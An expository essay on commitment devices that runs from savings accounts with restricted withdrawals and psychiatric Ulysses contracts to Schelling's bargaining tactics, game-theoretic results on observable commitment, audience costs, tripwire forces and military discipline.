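*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known trial of a commitment device, a bank account in the Philippines designed for people who wanted to restrict access to their own savings. Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of the bank, and a month later offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) accepted. After twelve months, average savings balances had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

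That comparison includes the 508 clients who turned the account down. If the offer made no difference to them, the account must have raised savings among the 202 who opened it by about 285 percentage points on average. A large percentage increase can still be a modest sum if people start with little in the bank, but as the saver in the example would predict, people with less access to their money saved more.

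The survey also included hypothetical choices between money at one date and money at another. Women who were more patient when choosing between two future dates than between today and a future date were more likely to open the account. A β below 1 produces this pattern of choices, so the account seems to have attracted people who could benefit from it.

Self-binding can also leave people worse off. In a later Philippine trial by the economist Anett John, a bank offered one group an account with regular instalments and another an account with restricted withdrawals, while a third group got neither offer. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 27% took up the instalment account and 42% the restricted one. But not everyone who promised the instalments paid them. John's own paper, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, finds that people who seemed well aware of their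 present bias were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. John suggests that people with partial self-knowledge choose weak commitments and then break them, while those with full self-knowledge are more cautious but choose contracts they will keep.

Partial self-knowledge can backfire for the saver. Suppose she believes that her β is 0.77, when it is really 0.7. She expects the presents to be worth 7.7 to her in October and spending to be worth 8, so she signs up for an account with a penalty of half a unit, which she thinks will be enough to stop her. In October, the presents are worth only 7, and spending is worth 7.5 even after the penalty, so she spends the money and pays the penalty too. By September's standard, she ends up with 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.25, less than the 5.6 she would have had without binding herself. A penalty of more than one unit would have stopped her.

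### Why few people bind themselves

Strotz thought that economists needed to explain why people don't precommit more often. Later evidence strengthens his question, since Laibson observes that usually only a minority of participants in experiments choose to commit themselves. One of his examples is a contract for giving up smoking, tested by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman. Participants also rarely pay much for commitment. In one experiment that Laibson cites, commitment was popular when it was free but not when participants had to pay for it. He adds that very few pure commitment products have reached the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. For example, two Yale economists and a business student created the company stickK.

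People do bind themselves less formally. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) cite evidence that shoppers buy tempting goods in small quantities even when larger packs are better value, and that many students set themselves deadlines for their assignments when given the choice. Such habits take little effort and allow exceptions.

A present-biased person may have good reason not to commit. Strotz's explanation was uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. Suppose there is some chance that an emergency in October will make the saver's money worth 20 to her at once. The club would keep her savings out of reach during the emergency. Judged in September, the club is worth 7 whatever happens, while the open account is worth 5.6 in a normal October and 0.7 × 20 = 14 in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is above one in six, the open account is worth more to her, even though she knows she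 will usually squander the money.

Laibson works out a similar trade-off for somebody with a chore to do, such as joining a pension plan. The effort costs her between nothing and $40 on any given day, depending on how busy she is, and $20 on average. Each day of delay costs her $5. She has a β of 0.7, knows it, and must decide in advance whether to bind herself to do the chore on the first day. If she does, her expected cost is $20. If she doesn't, she will wait for a day when the effort seems light enough, and by Laibson's equations her total expected cost, including the delay, is about $16. Without present bias she would be a little less choosy about the day, and her expected cost would be $15. Her present bias therefore adds only about $1 to her expected cost, while binding herself would add about $4.

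Other values reverse the result. If the effort is much the same every day, she loses little by fixing the date and has more reason to do so. But commitment is worthwhile only for a narrow range of values, and a $5 charge for setting up the contract eliminates most of that range. Overconfidence narrows it further. If the saver believes her β is 0.85, she expects the presents to be worth 8.5 in October, more than the 8 she would get from spending, so she sees no need for the club and then spends the money.

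Low demand therefore shows only that the drawbacks of self-binding often outweigh its benefits, not that it fails to increase control. People who expect surprises have reason to keep options that they will sometimes misuse. They also have reason to value the power to commit, since they can leave it unused until the temptation is strong and the future is fairly predictable.

### Psychiatric directives

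A psychiatric Ulysses contract is meant for patients whose mental illness comes in episodes during which they refuse treatment they wanted beforehand. While she is well, the patient authorizes a psychiatrist to have her admitted and treated in a future episode, even if she refuses at the time. Doctors use most advance directives when a patient can no longer express a wish, but under a Ulysses contract they override a wish she is expressing.

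In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a lecture on whether the law should help people bind themselves, Schelling (1982) called this proposal in some ways the epitome of his subject. He drew on an analysis by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who had found that a contract might serve such patients well and still conflict with much broader constitutional principles, including the right to travel and the ban on involuntary servitude.

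American law at the time gave people little help in binding themselves. Nobody could check into a weight-loss clinic and authorize the managers to hold him when he asked to leave. A person who thought himself dangerous could not commit himself to an institution that would keep him against his later wishes, unless he was dangerous enough to qualify for involuntary commitment. As Schelling put it, Dr Jekyll could ask to be locked up, but when Mr Hyde demanded to be let out, his keepers had to obey. The law enforces promises to other people, but a person can release himself from a promise to himself whenever he likes. Dutch mental health law has since recognized self-binding directives.

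The central dispute is whether doctors may override a patient's present refusal. The argument for overriding it is that she predicted exactly this refusal, and a contract that lapsed as soon as she objected would be useless to her. Schelling suggested that officials could inspect what a person was "screaming about". If someone who had signed up to be kept from heroin was screaming only for heroin, the officials could certify that the contract was working as intended.

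That test is harder to apply when the person claims to have learned something. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy his cigarettes. His new wish is reasonable, but if the contract lets him out for good reasons, somebody has to judge them, and he made the contract because he expected to be good at inventing reasons. Doctors face the same problem when a patient objects to a drug because of a side effect she had never experienced when she signed. They have to decide whether her objection comes from her illness or from her experience of the drug.

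The objection Schelling found most appealing was that people might not sign freely. A Los Angeles judge had offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilized. Once people can make binding promises, employers, parole boards and spouses can demand them. A hospital might likewise require a patient to sign a directive before discharging her early. She would then lose options without gaining any control, and the hospital would gain control over her.

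### Whose control increases?

So far, we have judged the outcome by the saver's valuations in September, and by those she gains control over December. By her valuations in October she loses, because she could have had 8 and the club holds her to 7. One could therefore object that no single agent has gained anything. On this view, the earlier self has power over the later one, as a jailer has over a prisoner, and sharing a body doesn't make the later self any freer.

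Schelling took a similar view, describing people with habits such as smoking, drinking and overeating as behaving like two rivals in a continual contest for control. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, connects Schelling's turn to self-management partly with a committee on substance abuse that he joined in 1976, which studied such habits. Schelling had also repeatedly tried to give up smoking.

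Schelling did not think that every change of mood creates a second self. A traveller who knows that he will want to watch a film tonight usually makes sure that his hotel room has a television. Another traveller asks for a room without a television, and might even pay extra for it, because he knows that he will want to watch the film. Both foresee their later wishes, but only the second is trying to defeat them. Schelling argued that the second traveller has no higher self that weighs his competing wishes fairly, only whichever self happens to be in charge.

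Schelling's hardest example came from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop, though he understands what will happen if they do. Schelling at first thought that the sailors were obviously right, and that in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he began to doubt what those thanks would prove, since they would come from the self that survives and no longer feels the iron. Someone who approves of the operation in advance, while comfortable, is not an impartial judge either. Schelling concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against a life, even his own, and that he was only taking sides when he agreed with the sailors.

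Schelling reports in a footnote Elster's reply that typically only one of the selves makes plans. The dieter hides the biscuits from her later self, but the self that wants biscuits doesn't fill the cupboard for next week's dieter to find. Elster proposed using this asymmetry to decide which self is authentic. The asymmetry also bears on control, because an agent can hardly control its life without aims that extend beyond the present moment.

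But the planning self does not always deserve support, because planning shows which self is better at getting its way, not whether the whole person benefits. Schelling worried that the wrong self might "get the jump" and use a binding contract to protect its power to keep liquor in the office or to terrorize the children. Similarly, an anorexic girl may plan carefully to defeat her own hunger.

Strotz offered a different reason to trust the earlier self. He agreed that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and he compared them to brothers who take turns managing a family estate, each inclined to favour himself. But he trusted a person's decisions about dividing her resources among future dates, as long as none of those dates was close. In September the saver has no immediate stake in either October or December, so she can compare them impartially. Schelling's point about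 the comfortable chair is still an objection, because distance can also make people careless about future pain. The objection is much weaker when the later self stands to lose a shopping trip than when he faces a hot iron.

The saver's disagreement with herself is also lopsided. In July, August and September she values the presents at 7 and the spending at 5.6, and she reverses that ranking only in October. The club enforces a preference that she holds nearly all the time against one that she holds briefly and expects to regret. Ulysses is in much the same position, since he wants to get home both before and after the song, and granting his wish to be untied would put an end to all his other aims. In both cases it seems fair to say that the person as a whole gains control, not just one of her selves, although anyone who thinks a person's current preference should always decide what she does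 now will disagree.

Gul and Pesendorfer's account avoids the objection, because the woman at lunch has only one set of preferences. That answer is convincing when people describe their cravings as an intrusion and are glad to be rid of them, but less convincing when the later self has reasons of its own. Schelling describes a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die, is relieved at midday that nobody listened, and pleads again the next night. The patient may be in agony at night and forget by day how bad it was, or may fall into a gloom at night that always lifts at dawn. Schelling thought that both selves might be authentic. If so, the question is how to treat two selves fairly when they want opposite things, and a contract signed at either hour would give one of them control by taking it from the other.

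## Schelling's tactics: binding oneself to move an opponent

Unlike the saver who joins a Christmas club because she expects to choose badly in October, a bargainer may need to bind himself because his opponent knows he would choose sensibly. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would accept as little as $16,000. At any price in between, both would rather make the deal than lose it, so each could give way and knows the other could too. Schelling found nothing in the logic of this situation that determines the price, since whoever concedes does so because he thinks the other won't.

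The buyer could say that $16,000 is his limit, but the owner has no reason to believe him. In his 1956 essay, Schelling suggests that the buyer make it true through an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. An owner who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The forfeit has to be large enough, because with only $1,000 at stake the buyer would still come out ahead at $18,500, and the owner could hold out for that.

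The buyer has gained power over the owner by making his own options worse, which is the central paradox of Schelling's essay. Qualities usually seen as strengths can therefore be handicaps in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that cannot collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse a more capable one.

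### Commitments, threats and promises

The buyer's bet is an unconditional commitment. It fixes what he will do regardless of what the owner does, and it has much the same effect as moving first.

A *threat*, in Schelling's sense, binds someone to do something he would rather not do if his opponent acts in a certain way. A country that says it will fight if invaded is usually only describing what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour does not want to strike, whether or not management refuses. It still has a reason to bind itself to strike, because it won't have to carry out the threat if it works. Even an enormous threat can be useful if people believe it. Prison for overtime parking would deter drivers very well if they believed the threat, but they find it too absurd to take seriously.

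A *promise* binds someone to the other party in a bargain, who can release him from it. People need promises whenever an agreement leaves one of them with a reason to cheat. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly give up the ability to inform, but may find no way to do so short of confessing something that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. Small steps can sometimes replace a binding promise. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, they can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment.

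Threats also depend on promises. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to a difference between two probabilities:

P(punishment if the opponent misbehaves) − P(punishment if the opponent behaves)

If an opponent expects a 90% chance of punishment after a provocation and a 10% chance otherwise, provoking raises his expected risk by 80 percentage points. If he expects a 90% chance either way, the threat gives him no reason to behave. A country that sounds eager to fight can therefore weaken its own threats. Myerson thinks weak countries tend to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while powerful countries tend to have more trouble convincing others of their restraint.

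### The entry game

A firm has a market to itself, and a rival is considering whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can either accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| | Incumbent gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 5 | 5 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | 0 | −5 |

The incumbent would like to threaten a price war. But once the rival has entered, fighting brings the incumbent 0 and accommodating brings it 5, so it will accommodate. The rival can work this out, so it enters and gets 5 rather than the 0 it would get by staying out.

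Suppose the incumbent removes the option to accommodate, perhaps by signing contracts that oblige it to undercut any newcomer's prices. A rival that enters will lose 5, so it stays out, and the incumbent earns 10, twice what it earned when it could accommodate. The incumbent never has to undercut anyone, which it would not have done if it were free to choose, so its gain comes entirely from the rival's decision to stay out.

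The rival may not change its plan, however. Its owner may be stubborn, or may not have heard about the contracts. Let q be the probability that the rival enters regardless. The bound incumbent then gets 10 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q, or

10(1 − q)

on average. An unbound incumbent gets 5 whichever kind of rival it faces, since both kinds enter. Binding pays if 10(1 − q) is greater than 5, which means that q has to be below one half. If one rival in five enters regardless, binding is worth 8 on average. If four in five do, it is worth only 2, and the incumbent would have done better to keep its options.

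The threshold depends on how much the incumbent would lose by carrying out its threat. If a price war brought it a loss of 10 instead of a profit of 0, the expected profit from binding would be 10(1 − q) − 10q, and binding would be worthwhile only if q were below one quarter. A more severe threat may be more likely to deter an opponent, but it also leaves the incumbent worse off if it has to be carried out.

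### Ways of tying one's hands

The simplest way to bind oneself is to send an agent to negotiate. A board of directors that cannot meet again for months may instruct a buyer's agent to pay no more than $16,000. American diplomats negotiating under a law passed by Congress are in a similar position if Congress won't reconvene in time to change it. An agent can also have different incentives from the person who sends him. An ordinary motorist may not be able to threaten a lawsuit convincingly, but his insurance company can, because it has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

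Another device is a public pledge. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that management can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who gets much less must be incompetent. They then cannot settle for $1.60 without losing their positions or control of the union. This works only if the members can see both the demand and the settlement. An employer with no such audience of its own may therefore insist on secret talks.

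The house buyer's bet is a contract with a third party, and its weakness is that the owner can offer that person a modest sum to cancel it. He may well accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer can protect himself by betting with many people, or with somebody who is hard to reach. Schelling thought that treaties in which strong countries promise to defend weak ones might work partly in this way, by relieving the strong country of an awkward freedom to stay out.

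People can also protect themselves by cutting communication. Kidnappers cannot collect a ransom if they cannot reach the victim's family, and Schelling suggested, perhaps impractically, that the law might confine all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Being out of reach does no good once an opponent has bound himself to carry out a threat, because a person who misses the message then only loses the chance to give in.

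A *tripwire* is a small force, perhaps far too weak to win, placed where an attacker can't avoid it and it can't escape. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such a force to a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without creating an uproar. Schelling's later chapter *The Art of Commitment*, in *Arms and Influence*, takes an extreme case from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. He explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them.

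Schelling connected these devices with a legal doctrine called the *last clear chance*. When only one of two drivers can still prevent a collision, the law holds that driver responsible. A bargainer who binds himself puts his opponent in that driver's position. An army that cuts off its own retreat does the same to an enemy who can still choose not to attack.

### Committing first

A commitment usually has to come before the opponent's. Before speaking to a driver, a police officer can write the car's number on a numbered ticket in ink he can't erase, which leaves him nothing to bargain about. If the driver reaches him before he writes it, the driver's threats may still work.

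The danger is clearest in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose that winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0, and a crash costs each driver 90. A driver who visibly disables his own steering wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both disable their steering at the same moment, they both lose 90. Let r be the probability that the other driver is disabling his steering too. Doing it blind is then worth

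10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r

on average, which is better than swerving only if r is below 10%.

Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) analyses a similar game in which two people decide whether to claim the same property. It has three *equilibria*, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. In two of them, one person claims the property and the other gives way. In the third, both choose at random and gain nothing on average. An early, visible commitment decides who gets the property.

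Bargainers who commit themselves by letter can get into the same trouble. If the buyer signs a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is in the post, they have no deal, although both would have preferred one. Schelling observed that a party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side's letter cannot deter him from writing his own. The other side has to hold back from committing itself to avoid a stalemate.

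### Being seen

An opponent cannot respond to a commitment that he doesn't know about, and a commitment can lose its value even if he sees it almost perfectly. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates this problem with two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Follower produces a moderate amount | Follower produces little |
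|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with a moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also produces a moderate amount, so both earn 6. If the leader can commit first and the follower sees the commitment, the leader produces a lot. The follower's best reply is to produce little, and the leader earns 7.

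Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's output, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. If she is sure that the leader will produce a lot, she will treat any report of a moderate output as a mistake and produce little anyway. But then the leader could secretly produce a moderate amount and earn 10. The follower can foresee this, so she can't be sure that the leader will produce a lot. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the original one, where both earn 6. Bagwell (1995) showed in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of moving first in such equilibria.

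Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has an equilibrium with some randomness that comes close to full commitment when the noise is small. In this equilibrium for the two firms, the leader produces a lot about 99.5% of the time and earns about 6.98. The follower usually, but not always, acts on a report of moderate output, which is enough to keep the leader from cheating. In the laboratory test reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), people played four versions of a similar game with reports of varying quality, and experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

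Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers are never completely certain what a leader will do, so they pay attention to what they see. They also consider a follower who sometimes sees the leader's output perfectly and sometimes sees nothing, without the leader knowing which. The leader can then keep the full advantage as long as the follower sees the output at least three quarters of the time. A follower who has seen the output will respond to it rather than to what she expected, so she will usually notice if the leader cheats. A 25% chance of seeing nothing can therefore do less harm than a 1% chance of seeing the wrong output.

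A commitment to a probability is harder to observe. An airport's security staff, for example, may want to commit to how often they patrol each terminal while keeping each day's patrol unpredictable. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows the advantage of this kind of commitment with the following game, in which the leader chooses a row and the follower a column.

| | Left | Right |
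|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the follower expects Up and chooses Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower chooses Right and she gets 2. She does even better if she commits to playing Down 51% of the time and Up 49% of the time. The follower still does better by choosing Right, and the leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the mixture approaches an even split, her average payoff approaches 2.5.

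An even split also leaves the follower indifferent between Left and Right. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who have to estimate the leader's probabilities from a limited number of past actions. If Conitzer's leader commits to an even split and the follower watches 101 rounds, he will see more Ups than Downs half the time and choose Left, so the leader averages 1.5 instead of 2.5. More observations don't solve this, because even a small error can make him choose Left. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, which eliminates the value of commitment.

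Muthukumar and Sahai recommend giving up a little of the ideal payoff to make the follower's response more reliable. If Conitzer's leader chooses Down 60% of the time, a follower who watches 101 rounds will draw the right conclusion about 98% of the time, and the leader will get about 2.36 on average. In simulations of randomly generated security games with five targets, Muthukumar and Sahai found that these adjusted commitments did much better on average than the textbook ones, even when attackers had many observations. The adjustment is unnecessary if the best commitment is to a single action, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

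### Being believed and being unable to back out

The entry game also shows how strongly the rival must believe a threat for it to work. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability b that the incumbent has removed its option to accommodate. Entering is then worth −5b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 10b, to the rival, which is negative only if b is above one half. If b is below one half, the rival enters, and an incumbent that is bound has to fight and gets 0. An incumbent that only pretends to be bound gets 10 if the rival believes it and 5 if the rival doesn't. Incumbents therefore have reason to say they are bound whether or not they are, so the rival has reason to doubt them.

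One reason for doubt is that most real commitments can be revoked. The chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) calls them partial, since a bargainer can usually abandon a position by accepting a penalty. If the incumbent incurs a penalty for accommodating the rival, it will prefer to fight only if the penalty exceeds 5. With a penalty of 3, the rival enters, and the incumbent accommodates and is left with only 2. The saver's commitment failed for the same reason, since the penalty for withdrawals was too small.

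Opponents can also help a bargainer escape his commitment. Schelling noticed that negotiators sometimes argue that the other side's principle, properly understood, permits a concession. A union that has pledged itself to pay "based on productivity" may find that "productivity" has several meanings. Once a threat has failed to deter, neither side wants it carried out, so any vagueness in its terms gives them a way out. A potential offender who foresees this has less reason to take the threat seriously. Schelling therefore advised attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, even if the real concern is its use.

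Weak commitments may still influence a bargain. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models people who try to commit before negotiating but may later find themselves free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcomes approach the generalized Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximizes a weighted product of the two sides' gains.

An opponent may also not know how much power someone has to commit. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, gives the example of a company that offers an interest rate to an investor, who decides how much to lend. The company later either repays the investor or lets a court seize its assets, so a company with more to lose can credibly promise a larger repayment. In the units of Li's model, a company with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer 20% interest and makes a profit of 0.16, while one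 with assets of 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50% and makes 0.25.

If investors cannot see the assets, the poorer company would copy the richer one's offer, attract the larger loan, and default. Li proves that both companies must then offer 20%, and both make 0.16. More generally, everyone does as well as if they were known to have the least power to commit in the group. The proof assumes that investors attribute an unexpected offer only to companies that could gain from making it, and it covers only a single transaction. Earlier research on long-term relationships found instead that private information of this kind does affect the contract.

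Li's result implies that disclosure helps only if it rules out the weakest case. A credit rating that places a company in a band lets it borrow on the terms the weakest company in that band could get. The usefulness of the power to commit thus depends on what others know about it.

### When limited commitment is worse than none

*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024; first released in 2022) shows that a small power to commit can harm its holder, although one might expect the holder to avoid harm by leaving it unused. In the model, a leader first commits to a range of actions. The leader and a follower then choose at the same time, with the leader restricted to that range.

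One of their examples again involves two firms choosing output. The leader produces 1 unit and earns a profit of 0.40 with full commitment, but produces 5/11 of a unit and earns about 0.12 with none. Now suppose the leader has to announce one of two ranges. The first covers outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the second covers everything else.

The leader would like to announce the second range and produce 5/11, as it would without commitment. But the follower might expect it to produce only 1/8, and so produce a lot itself. The leader's best choice within the range would then be 1/8, because the outputs it would prefer are in the other range, and it would earn about 0.02. To avoid this, the leader announces the first range, produces 1/3, and earns about 0.08, which is less than it would have earned without the power to commit.

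The leader in this example must make an announcement. Bizzotto and colleagues point out that if it could decline, it would be sure of at least the lowest profit it might earn without commitment. The example concerns an agent that has to bind itself and can choose only how, so it doesn't refute the idea that the power to commit is an additional option. Conitzer mentions a simpler case of a harmful commitment, announcing that one will play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

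Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, nevertheless finds that more commitment power never hurts the leader, the player who commits. In his model, the leader can build a reputation only for behaviour that outsiders can observe. For instance, they may see whether a guard is at the visible post, but not which of two hidden posts he is at. The more actions they can tell apart, the more commitment power the leader has. In one example with four actions, the leader's payoff is 2 if outsiders can't tell any of them apart, 3.5 if they can tell only which of two pairs her action belongs to, and 6.5 if they can distinguish all four.

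The two results differ mainly in what they assume when a game has several equilibria. Conitzer always picks the one best for the leader. Making more actions observable removes some equilibrium conditions, so every earlier outcome remains possible and the leader's best outcome cannot get worse. Bizzotto and colleagues allow for any equilibrium, including the one in which the follower has unfavourable expectations. When they too assume that the leader's announcement is always followed by the equilibrium she prefers, she gets at least as much as in her best outcome without commitment. In the output example, the follower would then expect 5/11, and the leader would earn 0.12.

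Neither assumption is right for every case. A leader may be able to establish the expectations that suit her if she can talk to the follower or has dealt with him many times, but she has less reason to count on this when she faces a suspicious stranger.

Conitzer also shows that a small change in what outsiders can distinguish can greatly change the value of commitment. In some games, nearly all of the value disappears if outsiders confuse just two of the leader's actions, while in others the leader gets nearly all of it if outsiders can separate the actions into any two groups. To see what is typical, he generated 1,000 games with random payoffs for each combination of game size and commitment power, and let the leader use a trusted mediator to send signals to both players. Most of the benefit came when outsiders went from seeing no difference between the leader's actions to distinguishing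 two groups. Random games may not resemble real conflicts, but the simulations suggest that a leader can gain from commitment even if outsiders can't tell every action apart.

### Commitment in the laboratory

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money would accept almost any offer, so in theory the proposer should keep nearly everything. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders commit beforehand to rejecting low offers. This should reverse the outcome, since the proposer then has to offer at least the responder's minimum or get nothing.

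The responders used their commitments to get more, but they got less than the theory predicts. They also demanded less than proposers did in the ordinary ultimatum game, although the two roles had the same incentives. Perhaps they thought a very greedy commitment would provoke the proposer into refusing out of spite, as Schelling's house seller might. In that case, q in the entry game would be greater than zero even when everyone understands the rules, and a moderate commitment would be sensible.

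A model by the economists Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum implies that commitments prevent agreements when two parties negotiate over a shared project and each keeps its own costs private. Another experiment, reported in *To Commit or not to Commit* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014), tested this in a laboratory. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for people who were not simply trying to maximize their earnings. The experiments therefore support the basic tactic better than they support exact predictions of how far people will push it or how often it will backfire.

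### Audience costs and tripwires

National leaders use the union officials' tactic when they make threats in public. Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the political damage a leader would suffer at home for backing down. In a 2018 paper, Myerson argues that a leader who makes a strong public statement puts his career at risk, because a country that broke its word might begin to restore its reputation by removing him. He also argues that democracies can make more credible long-term commitments than autocracies that rest on a small elite, as long as voters understand what they gain from their country's reputation.

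That condition is hard to meet, because Myerson thinks voters tend to value resolve more than restraint, so an audience that makes a leader's threats more credible could make his promises less credible. Schelling writes that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to tie themselves to public opinion, but he doesn't say which has the advantage.

Historical cases are poor evidence of the size of audience costs. If voters punish leaders severely for backing down, prudent leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. The leaders who do back down will then mostly be those who expected little punishment. Finding that voters rarely punished them could mean that voters don't much mind when leaders back down, or that the leaders who would have been punished most avoided making threats.

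Some leaders have tried to seem committed through their manner alone. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word. The French general Pierre Gallois admired this as shrewd deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling granted that such displays can be effective but doubted that the United States should rely on them. He preferred arrangements that would leave a government little choice but to respond, whatever its temperament.

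Tripwire forces are meant to commit a country to fight if they are attacked. In Schelling's example, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight if attacked. The United States would probably have had to help them, so Chiang had bound his ally as well as himself. Schelling thought this was shrewd for Chiang, but useful to the Americans only if they wanted to show that they would defend the island.

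A small force may deter an attacker because its deaths would make it very hard for the government that sent it to stay out of the war. But that government might still prefer to accept the loss, and an attacker may expect it to. Schelling had heard French people doubt whether American troops could be counted on to defend France. If an attacker has similar doubts, the troops are in the same position as the bound incumbent facing a sceptical rival, except that they may be too weak to fight for long.

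Peace along a guarded border doesn't show that the tripwire deterred an attack, because the other side may have feared the larger army behind it or may never have meant to attack. An attack doesn't prove that tripwires are useless either, since governments tend to put them where they already expect trouble. The same problem arises in the entry game, where an incumbent that has bound itself and faces no entrant cannot tell from its profits whether it deterred a rival or never had one.

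## Military discipline: binding soldiers so that the army can act

A government that posts a tripwire force on a border counts on its soldiers to be there when the attack comes, but any one of them may prefer to leave. Brennan and Tullock (1982), in *An economic theory of military tactics*, applied methodological individualism to war, explaining what an army does through the choices of the individuals in it. On that approach, a commander has to deal with both the enemy and his own men's good reasons for avoiding the fight. Strategists often describe an army as a single player that carries out whatever it decides, which hides this problem.

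### The soldier's dilemma

Friedman (1984), in *The Economics of War*, imagines a line of men with long spears facing a cavalry charge. If they all stand, they will probably stop the horsemen and most of them will live. If they all run, the horsemen will catch and kill most of them. But each man controls only his own spear, and in a large army one spear hardly affects whether the line holds. Suppose these are his chances of surviving:

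| | The others stand | The others run |
|---|---|---|
| **He stands** | 90% | 5% |
| **He runs** | 95% | 30% |

Running is safer in both columns. If the others stand, the runner misses the fighting, and if they run, he at least has some chance of getting away. Every man can reason this way, so they all run, and each has a 30% chance of living instead of the 90% chance he would have had if they had all stood. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

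Unlike the Christmas saver, the spearman has no reason to distrust his own later judgement. Chaining himself to his post when no one else did would lower his chance of surviving from 95% to 90% if the line held, and from 30% to 5% if it broke. He needs something that holds the others in place, and he may accept the same restraint himself in exchange.

Soldiers with long-range weapons are more likely to hide than to run. Friedman cites a study of American troops in the Second World War, which found that men carrying the Browning Automatic Rifle, a much more powerful weapon than the ordinary rifle, were the most likely to fire. He explains that a man with this weapon has more to gain by fighting, because his fire may well decide whether the enemy overruns his position. Sergeants may also have given the weapon to the keenest men.

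### Punishment, formation and drill

Suppose the army hangs men who run, and a runner has a one-in-five chance of hanging if his side wins. His chance of surviving when the line holds falls from 95% to 76%, which is worse than the 90% he would have by standing. When the line breaks, however, nobody is left to punish him, and running is still safer. His best choice now depends on what he expects the others to do. If he thinks the line will break with probability p, standing is safer when

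0.90(1 − p) + 0.05p > 0.76(1 − p) + 0.30p

which is true if p is below about 36%. Friedman uses the same reasoning to explain why some commanders keep winning. After a few victories, their soldiers expect to win again, so they stand, and the army wins. Another army with equally harsh laws may collapse because its soldiers expect it to.

A commander can avoid this weakness by placing a second line of soldiers behind the first, with orders to kill anyone who runs. The threat works during the battle, whether or not the army wins. But the second line can't fight the enemy while it watches the first, and if the front line dies, the men behind it have the same reason to run, unless a third line is watching them.

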